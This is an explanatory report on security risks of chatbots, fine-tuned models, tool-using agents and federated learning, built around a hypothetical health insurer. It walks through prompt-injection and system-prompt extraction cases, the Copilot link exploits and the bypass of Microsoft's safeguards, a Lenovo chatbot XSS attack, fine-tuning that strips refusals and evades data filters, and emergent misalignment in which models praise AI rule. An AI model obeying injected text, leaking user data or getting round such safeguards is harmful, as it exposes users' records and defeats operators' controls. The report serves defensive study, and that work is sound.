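# Security risks of customer-facing, fine-tuned, tool-using and federated AI systems

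## How the four deployment patterns work and who can reach them

Organisations deploy machine-learning models in several ways, and each exposes the model to different people. A public chatbot takes messages from strangers. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specific dataset, often a company's private records. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and using tools such as email or a database. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together while each keeps its data on its own systems. The security of these systems is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how models learn from data and respond to input.

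Security engineers usually start from a threat model, which describes what needs protecting, who might attack it, what the attackers can reach and what they want. Each of the four deployment patterns needs its own threat model, even when the underlying AI model is the same.

A hypothetical health insurer uses all four patterns. Its website has a claims chatbot that anyone can open. In its call centre, a model that the insurer fine-tuned on transcripts of past calls drafts replies for staff. An agent with access to the claims mailbox and claims records handles routine correspondence. The insurer also trains a fraud model jointly with nine other insurers, and none of the ten may show the others its customers' claims.

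### Weights and the context window

A language model is a very large formula. Its weights, often billions of numbers set during training, determine how it behaves. To produce an answer, software feeds text through the formula to get a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picks one, appends it and runs the formula again. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights. The context window is all the text the model reads while producing one answer. The model keeps nothing between answers, so the chat software resends the earlier conversation each time.

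Outsiders can therefore affect a model through its context window or its weights. Text in the context window changes one answer or conversation, unless a program stores it and brings it back later. A change to the weights reaches everyone who uses the model until someone replaces it. Information also flows out of the model, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) organizes its survey around both directions, covering how data can corrupt a model and how a model can reveal data. The two interact, and the survey cites work in which poisoning, the corruption of training data, made it easier to find out which records a model had learned from.

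When a member asks the insurer's chatbot whether her plan covers physiotherapy, her question is only a small part of what the model reads. Before the question, the model reads the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to answer questions about claims, give no medical advice and stay polite. It also reads passages from the insurer's policy documents. The insurer's software has already split these documents into passages and converted each into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar matters have similar lists. It converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it lets the chatbot answer from this year's price list without retraining. If the member has logged in, the software also adds the status of her claim.

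All of this reaches the model as one run of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets text typed into a web form run as database commands. A developer can put tags around the retrieved passages or add a warning that they are reference material only, but the tags and the warning are also text in the same window, and the model may ignore them.

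Anyone who can edit a policy document can also write into the context window of the insurer's chatbot, so the user does not fully control what the model receives. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) says that a chatbot's user does have full control, which is roughly right for a bare chatbot.

### Three ways to fine-tune

Each fine-tuning example pairs an input with the output the developer wants. The training program measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The insurer's pairs come from its call transcripts, with the caller's question as the input and an experienced clerk's reply as the desired output.

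Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which gets expensive because a company with five specialised versions of a model has to store and run five complete models. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that many developers use instead, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, the method can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. Its quality matched or beat full fine-tuning across the four model families tested in the paper.

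The saving comes from a piece of matrix arithmetic. A layer of the model multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $\theta_0$, with $k$ rows and $d$ columns. LoRA adds a second term:

$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x$$

Here $\theta_A$ is an $r \times d$ matrix and $\theta_B$ is a $k \times r$ matrix, with $r$ far smaller than $k$ or $d$. If $k$ and $d$ are both 4,096 and $r$ is 8, the original matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers and the two adapter matrices together hold 65,536. *BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on a later variant, explains that training usually starts with $\theta_B$ at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. After training, the developer can add the product to the original weights, $\theta = \theta_0 + \theta_B \theta_A$, and the merged model takes no more computation to run than the original.

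An adapter is a small separate file that people can publish, download and swap until someone merges it into the model's weights. Separating it after that requires a copy of the original model.

The remaining route is a provider's hosted service, where the customer never holds the weights. Under OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer uploads a file of at least ten example prompts with the desired answers. OpenAI updates the weights on its own machines and returns a model name to use in requests. OpenAI is now closing this service. Its *Deprecations* lists the cutoff dates for new training jobs as May 7, 2026 for organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, July 2, 2026 for those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and January 6, 2027 for everyone else. Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

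The threat model depends partly on who holds the weights. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* separates organisations that train a model, operate one, or call one over the internet, and warns the callers about the information that each call discloses. Hosted fine-tuning also discloses the whole training file. The insurer instead downloaded a base model whose developer publishes the weights, and it trains an adapter in its own data centre. This keeps the transcripts in the building but makes the insurer rely on a model file that somebody else made.

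### The agent loop

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, with a description of each. The model reads its context window and writes a request to call one of the tools. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps.

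Suppose a physiotherapy practice emails the insurer to ask why it has not been paid. The agent reads the email and looks up the claim number in the claims database. The record shows that an invoice date is missing, so the agent emails the practice to ask for it and marks the claim as pending. By that last step, the context window holds the insurer's instructions, an outsider's email and a confidential claims record as one text, and the agent's next action depends on all three.

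Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes between workflows and agents. In a workflow, a programmer sets the order of the steps in code. In an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. This difference affects security because hostile text in a workflow can corrupt a step but cannot add a new one, while in an agent it might do both.

Willison (2025) praises a guide by the writer Chip Huyen for dividing tools into read-only actions, such as looking up a claim, and write actions, such as sending an email or changing a record. The division is useful but imperfect, because a read-only web search still sends a query outside the organization, and that query can carry information with it.

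### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) introduced federated learning, which researchers at Google devised with phones in mind. The participants, called clients, keep their data and exchange only model weights with a central server. The method suits many kinds of model. The insurers' fraud model is a plain classifier that takes a claim and returns a score.

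A round begins when the server sends the current weights, $w_t$, to the clients. With phones it picks a random fraction of them; with ten insurers it can simply use all ten. Each client splits its own records into batches. For every batch $b$ it computes the gradient, the direction in which the error $\ell$ rises fastest, and moves its copy of the weights a small step $\eta$ the opposite way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

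After one or more passes through its records, client $k$ returns its new weights, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages what it has received:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

$K$ is the number of clients, $n_k$ is the number of records that client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total. The new model is a weighted average in which large clients count for more. If the ten insurers hold a million claims between them and the smallest holds 20,000, its share is 0.02. If the smallest insurer then returns 0.50 for one model weight and the others each return 0.30, the new value is 0.304. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins.

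Every round starts by giving all clients the same model, because averaging neural networks that started from different weights can give a poor model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks that recognise handwritten digits, training the two networks in each pair on different samples of 600 images. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone.

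The privacy case for federated learning is that clients send model updates instead of raw data. McMahan and colleagues argue that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less, though they grant that the benefit depends on what is in the update and that clients must still place some trust in the server. They don't address clients that send corrupted updates. That was reasonable in a paper about communication efficiency, but an insurer sharing a model with nine competitors has to consider such clients.

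### Four threat models

Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities that an attacker of a generative model may have: querying it, changing material it will read, changing its training data, and changing the model itself. The table shows who has such capabilities in each of the insurer's systems. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), a paper from the security firm NCC Group, lists what an attacker might want: secrets in prompts and training data, the model's structure, the interfaces it can call, and the computing power it runs on.

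| The insurer's system | Who can write into the context or the weights | Who can read what comes out | What it can do unaided | What is worth stealing or corrupting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-facing: claims chatbot | Context: any visitor, the insurer, editors of policy documents. Weights: the model's developer | The visitor who asked | Search policy documents, fetch a logged-in member's claim status, answer | The system prompt, claim details, the accuracy of advice on cover, computing power |
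| Fine-tuned: call-centre model | Context: call-centre staff. Weights: the base model's publisher, the insurer's training team, callers (through transcripts) | Call-centre staff; a thief with the adapter and base model can query them freely | Draft a reply, which staff check and send | Callers' health and payment details, the weights, the reliability of drafts |
| Tool-using: claims agent | Context: anyone who emails the claims mailbox, staff, anyone whose words enter a claims record. Weights: the model's developer | Staff, recipients of its emails, operators of outside tools | Read mail, look up and change claims, send email | The mailbox, claims records, login credentials, the outcome of claims |
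| Federated: fraud model | Input: whoever files a claim. Weights: all ten insurers and the server | Each insurer gets every new model; in the basic scheme the server also sees each update | Score claims; staff decide what to do | Each insurer's claims data, the model's ability to catch fraud |

Callers are easy to overlook because they have no account on the training system, but what they say on the phone is transcribed and used to train the model.

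The agent's position is harder to defend. Brauchler advises treating the language model itself as a possible attacker and denying it access to anything an attacker should not have. On a strict reading, the insurer should not run this agent, because strangers can write to the claims mailbox and no stranger should see the claims records. The insurer can split the work between systems, restrict the agent's tools or have a clerk approve outgoing messages, but each option makes the agent less convenient.

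Other sources divide the field differently. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* has separate entries for predictive AI and for groups of agents, while Moia and colleagues treat federated learning as one way of keeping an application or an agent up to date. Real systems also mix the patterns. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents that run on fine-tuned models from public repositories such as Hugging Face, with memory and web search attached, a pairing of tools it calls common among people who host their own models. The insurer could easily mix patterns too, by running its claims agent on the call-centre model to save money. Before that change, the publisher of the base model could at worst influence drafts that a clerk would read before sending. Afterwards, the publisher could influence which records the agent opens and which emails it sends.

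## What outsiders can get from a customer-facing chatbot

Of the insurer's four systems, the claims chatbot faces the most ordinary attacker, a stranger with a web browser. The stranger has no account and can't access the model's weights, but his messages go into the same context window as the insurer's instructions. A message that makes the model disregard those instructions is a direct prompt injection. For example, the stranger might claim to be a supervisor and tell the chatbot to confirm cover for a treatment that the policy excludes.

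How often this works depends heavily on the model and the business. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested five models with 100 attack messages across ten customer-service settings, each message seeking an undeserved benefit such as a refund. Two language models graded every reply from 0 to 5 for how far it complied, and a 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. After adjustment for the setting and the grader, the attack success rate was 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o and did worse, so upgrading a model doesn't necessarily make a chatbot safer. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time on airline support and about 4% of the time on a healthcare portal, the closest match to the insurer.

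The 4% figure should not reassure the insurer much, because it rests on roughly ten messages and a real attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 50 attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one success. Zhang also graded only the first reply, which leaves out attackers who persuade a model over a long conversation. On the other hand, the tested chatbots had no tools, so they could promise a refund but not pay one. The figures are from late 2025, and all five models now have successors.

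*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested customer-service agents and found that some agents performed ordinary work almost equally well but differed sharply in how often direct attacks on them succeeded. A company therefore can't judge a model's resistance to attack from how well it does the job. Direct attacks worked best when they tried to get an agent to misstate company policy or take part in financial fraud.

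A chatbot can also misstate policy without any attacker, and the company may then have to pay. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), Moffatt had relied on fare information from the airline's chatbot when he booked a flight to his grandmother's funeral. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that a British Columbia tribunal found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded him C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission", according to the law firm Lerners. The legal test also required Moffatt to have relied on the statement and lost money as a result, so someone who tricked a chatbot into promising a refund would probably fail.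 The case is also a weak precedent. The legal scholar Steve Hedley described it at the time as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many more like it.

### Hidden instructions and documents

Some outsiders want to read what the operator put in the context window, which can include the system prompt, retrieved documents and descriptions of the chatbot's tools. Operators often add a line telling the model not to reveal any of it.

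Telling a chatbot not to reveal its system prompt does very little to protect it. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models with known system prompts. An automated attacker tried to recover the prompts, and its reconstructions were scored on how close they came to the originals in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.719 with no protection and 0.676 with a "do not reveal" instruction, a reduction of 6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the score rose slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616. A much longer instruction, which described the known attack techniques and how to respond to them, brought the average down to 0.587. Because the scores measure similarity of meaning, 0.719 doesn't mean that the attacker got 72% of the text.

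The same paper claims success against all 41 commercial models it tried, 33 of them with a single request. Taken at face value, that figure would be a poor guide for the insurer, because for most of these models the researchers had no original prompt to compare with and counted an extraction as successful when repeated attempts gave similar answers. In 68% of cases they recovered only a basic identity and generic guidelines, which a model might recite with no hidden prompt. Only Grok gave word-for-word text. The evidence is stronger for the few products whose real prompts are public. The reconstruction of Grok's prompt scored 0.89 against the version published by its developer, xAI.

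*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) criticises earlier tests as too simple and proposes measuring how much an extracted prompt helps with a later attack. This would be more useful to the insurer than a similarity score, because an attacker may need only a rough paraphrase of the prompt.

An instruction to keep a secret can't protect it, because the model has to read the secret to use it, and the secret then affects the probability of every word in the answer. The instruction is just more text in the same context window, so it makes some disclosures less likely but rules none out.

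Suppose the insurer's system prompt contains a rule that claims under $500 skip manual review, so that the chatbot can tell members how long to wait. A fraudster can work out the threshold by asking how long claims of different amounts take, such as $400 and $600. A filter that scans replies for the rule's wording won't catch this. The insurer could leave the rule out of the prompt and give everyone the same estimate. Passwords and access keys never need to be in the context window, because the program that carries out the model's tool calls can hold them.

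### Other customers' records

A worse leak occurs when the chatbot can fetch data that its user has no right to see. When a logged-in member asks about her claim, the model writes a request containing the claim number, and the insurer's software runs it on the claims database. The software needs its own database account, and the easy choice is one that can read every claim. If the member types her neighbour's claim number, the database then returns the neighbour's record, because it checks the software's access rights instead of hers. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

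The insurer could tell the model to discuss only the member's own claims, but that is another instruction in the context window. If it works 99% of the time and claim numbers run in sequence, an attacker with one account and a simple script could request 10,000 claims and expect to get about 100 records.

It is safer not to let the model decide whose claims a visitor can see. The lookup tool can take the member's identity from the website's login session, which the model can't change, and return a claim only if it belongs to that member. Visitors who haven't logged in get no claims. Even if an attacker fully controls the model's output, he can see only his own claims.

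Document search needs the same care. The insurer's chatbot currently searches policy documents, which any member may read. If someone adds old claim letters to the same index to improve the answers, a question about knee surgery could bring up a stranger's letter on the subject, even if nobody is attacking the system. Each passage needs a label saying who may read it, and the software should apply the labels before it searches. If it picks the five closest passages and then discards any the member may not read, it may have nothing left to give the model.

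Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant, runs with the permissions of the employee using it. This stops employees from using Copilot to read each other's mail, but it doesn't protect an employee's mail from an outsider who can make that employee's own session request it.

### One click on a link

*Reprompt*, an account by the data-security company Varonis of a flaw it found in the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot, shows how an outsider could obtain a user's name. A link to Microsoft's real website could carry a prompt in its address. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot ran the prompt in the victim's logged-in session as if the victim had typed it. Following the prompt, Copilot added the victim's name to a web address on the attacker's server and opened that address, which sent the name to the attacker.

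Microsoft had two safeguards against this. Copilot usually wouldn't open an address without a reason, and it could remove sensitive data from the address before opening it. The researchers got around the first safeguard by presenting the request as a puzzle. The second covered only the initial web request, so they told Copilot to make every call twice and compare the results. In a test with a secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first request and sent it in the second.

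The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, such as to provide the user's location and then a summary of the last conversation. These replies were indirect prompt injections because they reached the model through material it fetched. Anyone inspecting the original link would have seen only the opening prompt. The exchange continued even after the victim closed the tab.

Microsoft received the report of Reprompt in August 2025, according to The Next Web, and patched the vulnerability on January 13, 2026, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot vulnerability allowed attackers to quietly steal your personal data* (2026). Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, but five months later Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a different attack, also starting with a prompt in a link, on that product's enterprise search.

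The consumer version of Copilot had another such flaw. For Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), researchers asked Copilot why a link couldn't run a prompt automatically, and kept asking about its refusals. While explaining why it was impossible, Copilot named an undocumented setting for web addresses. When the researchers added the setting to a link, the prompt ran automatically. This let them read email in a connected Gmail account, including a message containing a password. According to *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, a notice from Sri Lanka's national computer emergency team (Sri Lanka CERT), Microsoft received the report in December 2025 and released fixes on August 18, 2026.

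If the insurer lets links open its chatbot with a question already filled in, the chatbot should wait for the member to press send. Its checks on outgoing data should cover every request, including repeats.

### Output that a browser runs

The insurer's chatbot has no tool for opening web addresses, but the member's browser opens them routinely. If a website displays a chatbot's answer as part of the page, any code in the answer may run in the browser. This is a form of cross-site scripting, an old web flaw in which an attacker gets his own code into a page that someone else opens.

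Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, Lena, had this flaw, as Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) reported in August 2025. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) gives the steps. Researchers sent one 400-character message that began with a question about a laptop. It asked for the answer in HTML, the language of web pages, with an image from an address that didn't exist. When the image failed to load, the HTML told the browser to send its session cookies to the researchers' server. A session cookie keeps a person logged in to a website, so anyone who copies it may be able to act as that person.

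Lenovo's server saved the answer in the conversation history with the code intact. An attacker could then ask for a human, and when a support agent opened the conversation, the agent's browser would run the code and send the agent's cookie to the attacker. With that cookie, the attacker might get into the support system and read other customers' chats. Cybernews also warns that an attacker could install backdoors and move to other computers, but its researchers didn't try either. Lenovo fixed the flaw after they reported it.

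The usual remedy is to convert the answer so that the browser shows code as plain text, but this has to happen before the browser displays the answer. In SearchLeak, a flaw Varonis found in Copilot, Microsoft's software neutralised HTML only once the answer was finished, while the browser displayed the answer as it arrived. The injected prompt made Copilot find an email and put the email's title in an image address, and the browser requested the image before the HTML was neutralised. Microsoft also restricted which sites images could come from, but it allowed Bing, its own search engine, which would fetch the attacker's address on request. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has since fixed it.

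The insurer should sanitize each piece of an answer before any browser displays it. This includes staff browsers, because a clerk's session gives access to far more records than a visitor's.

Chatbot products can have such flaws without any prompt injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-11952* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes one in the Oct8ne chatbot, where an attacker could put code into a chat transcript that the software sent by email. Most detailed public accounts of prompt attacks on chatbots describe what researchers managed to do, and evidence of real thefts is scarce. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had exploited CoSnitch, and CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* reports that it is unclear whether criminals had used the Lenovo flaw. Such demonstrations can't establish that prompt attacks cause more breaches than weak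 passwords or open databases do.

### Running up the bill

An outsider can also cost the insurer money without stealing anything. Model providers generally charge by the token, a fragment of text, for both what the model reads and what it writes. Since the chat software resends the earlier conversation with every message, long conversations become expensive quickly. If each turn includes $s$ tokens of instructions, documents and new question, and each exchange adds $m$ tokens to the history, then over $n$ turns the model reads

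$$ns + m\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. With $s$ at 3,000 and $m$ at 1,000, a conversation of 50 turns comes to 1,375,000 tokens, about nine times as many as 50 separate questions. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, that is about $4. A script that held 10,000 such conversations would cost the insurer about $41,000, before counting the answers.

There is little public evidence of this attack on customer chatbots. The Hacker News briefly mentions two related flaws in tools for developers. One could drain a customer's computing quota through a protocol that connects models to tools, and the other could let non-administrators change spending controls in the coding tool Cursor and Amazon's Bedrock service.

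The insurer can limit the length of messages, answers and conversations, and the number of requests from each visitor. An attacker can get around the request limit by using many internet addresses, so the insurer also needs a cap on total spending. But an attacker who uses up the shared budget shuts down the chatbot for everyone, which is a reason to reserve part of the budget for logged-in members.

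## How fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or getting into someone else's phone. This safety training changes the model's weights. When a customer later fine-tunes the model, they change the weights again or add an adapter to them, and the model may then answer requests it used to refuse. This can happen even when every new training example is harmless.

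The insurer runs this risk with its call-centre model. It took a base model that already refused some requests and trained an adapter on transcripts in which clerks answer nearly everything callers ask. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) warns that good performance on the intended task can hide a loss of safety, so the insurer's ordinary quality checks might not reveal any damage. For now a clerk reads every draft, which limits the harm.

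### What the fine-tuning loss leaves out

The number that fine-tuning tries to reduce is called the loss. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give the standard version, which for $N$ training pairs is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a caller's question, $y_i$ is the clerk's reply, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that reply. The loss falls as the clerks' replies become more probable. A reply with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the average, and one with probability 0.9 contributes 0.11.

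A request that appears in none of the pairs does not affect the loss. Suppose two versions of the model are equally good at drafting replies about claims, but only one refuses to explain how to forge a prescription. If no caller in the transcripts asked about forgery, both versions have the same loss, so the training does not favour the one that refuses.

Researchers usually measure the loss of refusals by sending the model a list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. Papers call the share of requests it answers the attack success rate, even when the training data were harmless and there was no attacker.

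*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples for five passes broke its refusals and cost less than $0.20. Harmless training data could also weaken them. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but later experiments have found both effects in newer models.

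### Why refusals are fragile

One explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model forget how to refuse. Neural networks often lose earlier skills when they train on new examples, because the loss no longer includes the old ones. Longer training weakens refusals more, which fits this account. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 28.5% after five passes over the data and 45% after twenty. Training on school maths problems raised the rate less, to 7.6% after five passes and 14.5% after twenty.

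The damage is easy to reverse, however, which suggests that the model hasn't forgotten much. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), a largely overlapping team, trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate to 95.5%. Further training on a single refused request brought the rate down to zero. One example can't teach a model to recognise every kind of harmful request, so most of that ability must have survived. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards refusals, which would account for both the fragility and the easy recovery.

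Another explanation is that safety training mainly shapes the first few words of an answer. The log probability of a whole answer is a sum over its fragments, and each term depends on the fragments before it:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

An answer that starts with "I can't" will probably continue as a refusal, while one that starts with "Sure" will probably comply. If safety training did little more than make "I can't" a more likely opening, a small change in how answers start would undo it. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's relative scores for "I" and "Sure" as the first word reliably indicated lost safety. The score for "Sure" rose significantly even when the harmful training answers began with "I can help".

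Defences that protect the opening words of a model's reply help. In the *Safety at One Shot* tests, one of them cut the attack success rate after database training from 15.4% to 3.3%. But the opening words can't fully explain how fine-tuning weakens refusals, because *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that gets past defences that act only on those words.

The third explanation is that the weight changes that improve a task partly overlap with those that weaken refusals. Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested this by computing two gradients during training, one for the task and one for refusing harmful requests. They usually pointed in somewhat opposite directions, even when the task was maths or code. The refusal gradient was also concentrated in few directions. In Llama, ten directions accounted for 85% of its squared size, compared with 45% for the maths gradient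 and 35% for the code gradient.

The researchers then removed the conflicting part of each task update. After database training, Llama's attack success rate was 0% instead of 28.5%, and its score on the task fell only from 98.3% to 98.0%. This is the strongest evidence for any of the three explanations, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the damage disappeared. It isn't conclusive, though, because maths training with this method lowered Mistral's attack success rate from 23.6% before any fine-tuning to 1.8%. Removing conflicts should preserve refusals, but it isn't clear why it would add so many. Part of the reason may be that the method keeps any task updates that happen to improve safety.

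The explanations may all be partly right. A few directions in the weights could control the opening words of an answer, and ordinary training could weaken those directions without erasing what the model has learned about harmful requests.

### Accidental damage

An honest customer's fine-tuning may weaken a model's refusals a lot or not at all, depending on the data and the model. Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on three harmless datasets and measured the attack success rate each time.

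| Model | Before fine-tuning | After database queries | After school maths | After conversation summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 1.5% | 18.5% | 7.6% | 30.9% |
| Mistral, 7B | 23.6% | 34.5% | 29.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.1% | 27.0% | 14.5% | 33.9% |

The rate rose in all nine cases. The conversation summaries did the most harm. They are the closest of the three to the insurer's call transcripts, although summarising a conversation is a different task from answering a caller. The exact figures call for some caution because, for Llama and database queries, two papers by overlapping teams report 18.5% and 28.5% from the same starting rate.

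*RefusalGuard* (2026) also found that maths training substantially weakened the safety of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did.

In other tests, fine-tuning did almost no damage to refusals. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama and Qwen models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. A language model graded their replies to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). On one standard set of requests, the average scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.13. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, trained two small models on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate fell from 100% to 99%, while Llama-3.2-3B's rose from 82% to 95%.

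The studies differ in their data, length of training and method of judging answers, so comparing them doesn't show which of these differences explains the gap. Alpaca covers many subjects in the style of a helpful assistant, while a database or summary dataset trains a model on one narrow format. The insurer's transcripts probably fall between the two.

Wang and colleagues propose a more specific cause. They built a second dataset of harmless requests that the model tended to refuse, paired with ordinary, helpful answers. Training on 1,000 of these examples raised the average grades to between 2.08 and 2.82, while openly harmful training data gave between 4.59 and 4.74. They interpret this to mean that the model learned to replace refusals with answers and carried this over to harmful requests. As the share of such examples in a 1,000-example training set rose from 10% to 100%, the attack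 success rate rose from 11% to 94%, with most of the increase above a share of 70%.

The researchers built that dataset deliberately, but an honest business could have some similar examples in its data. Callers ask the insurer which doses of a medicine are dangerous, or whether it covers treatment after an overdose. A cautious base model may refuse some of these questions, while the clerks answer them properly. The insurer shouldn't delete these calls, because they are among the most important to handle well. It can check how many of the training questions the base model refuses, and test the fine-tuned model more carefully if the number is high.

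### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change behaviour that has little to do with refusals. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as praise for AI rule over humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the training requests said the insecure code was for a security class, so the flawed code alone can't have caused it.

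In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad advice, including bad medical advice. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights.

The medical version is the worrying one for a health insurer, because some of the insurer's transcripts must contain mistaken advice. But these experiments used datasets full of bad answers, and a few errors among thousands of sound replies influence a model much less. A test of refusals alone might miss the problem, because Betley and colleagues' model still refused most directly harmful requests.

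### Deliberate abuse of a hosted service

Someone can deliberately fine-tune a powerful model to remove its refusals. If they use a hosted service, the provider's obvious safeguard is to screen the uploaded training file.

Screening fine-tuning data works unevenly, and which filter works better depends on the kind of example. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 openly harmful ones, and the attack success rate was 98%. Removing everything flagged by Llama Guard, Meta's content classifier, before fine-tuning reduced the rate to 7%, while using OpenAI's moderation tool reduced it only to 75%. They also tested 100 examples that weaken refusals without containing openly harmful text. With these, the rate was 75% with no filter, 53% with Llama Guard and 29% with OpenAI's tool.

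Filtering for harmful content cannot catch a training file that contains none. Li and colleagues reproduced an attack that uses only ten harmless questions and answers and deliberately makes the model overfit, or learn the examples too closely. Refusal rates fell from 74% to 6% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 100% to 22% for Qwen3-4B. The survey's abstract states that purely benign samples can compromise safety, which is true of this attack but not of the survey's ordinary training on Alpaca.

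The measurement also overstates the danger somewhat. Li and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in the replies to 50 harmful requests and counted any reply without one as a success for the attacker, even if it was useless or confused. Attack success rates and the harmfulness of replies can differ widely. In Wang and colleagues' test, the model with a 94% attack success rate had an average harm grade of only 2.47 out of 5.

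A content filter would also miss the data Wang and colleagues constructed, since Llama Guard flagged none of it. A provider therefore has to test the fine-tuned model as well as the training file. In federated training of a language model, a single client could weaken refusals in a similar way through its updates, and the server might never see the examples that caused the damage.

These papers describe experiments and don't show how often customers abuse hosted services. OpenAI's plan to stop all new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027 will remove one way to weaken refusals, but anyone who can download a model's weights can still fine-tune it without a provider's screening.

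### What the defences cost

A defence can act before, during or after fine-tuning. Zhang, He and colleagues compared eight defences using Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model that they fine-tuned on database queries. The last column gives the computing time each defence added.

| Defence | When it acts | Attack success rate | Score on the task | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.4% | 99.4 | – |
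| Vaccine: safety training under simulated disturbance | Before | 14.6% | 99.4 | 1.09 |
| Lisa: alternates task and safety examples | During | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| BackdoorAlign: ties refusals to a secret prefix | During | 6.9% | 91.5 | 0.21 |
| ConstrainedSFT: limits changes to the first words | During | 3.3% | 98.5 | 0.25 |
| STAR-DSS: adjusts training fragment by fragment | During | 0.0% | 99.0 | 2.45 |
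| Antidote: removes suspect weights | After | 10.8% | 92.5 | 0.04 |
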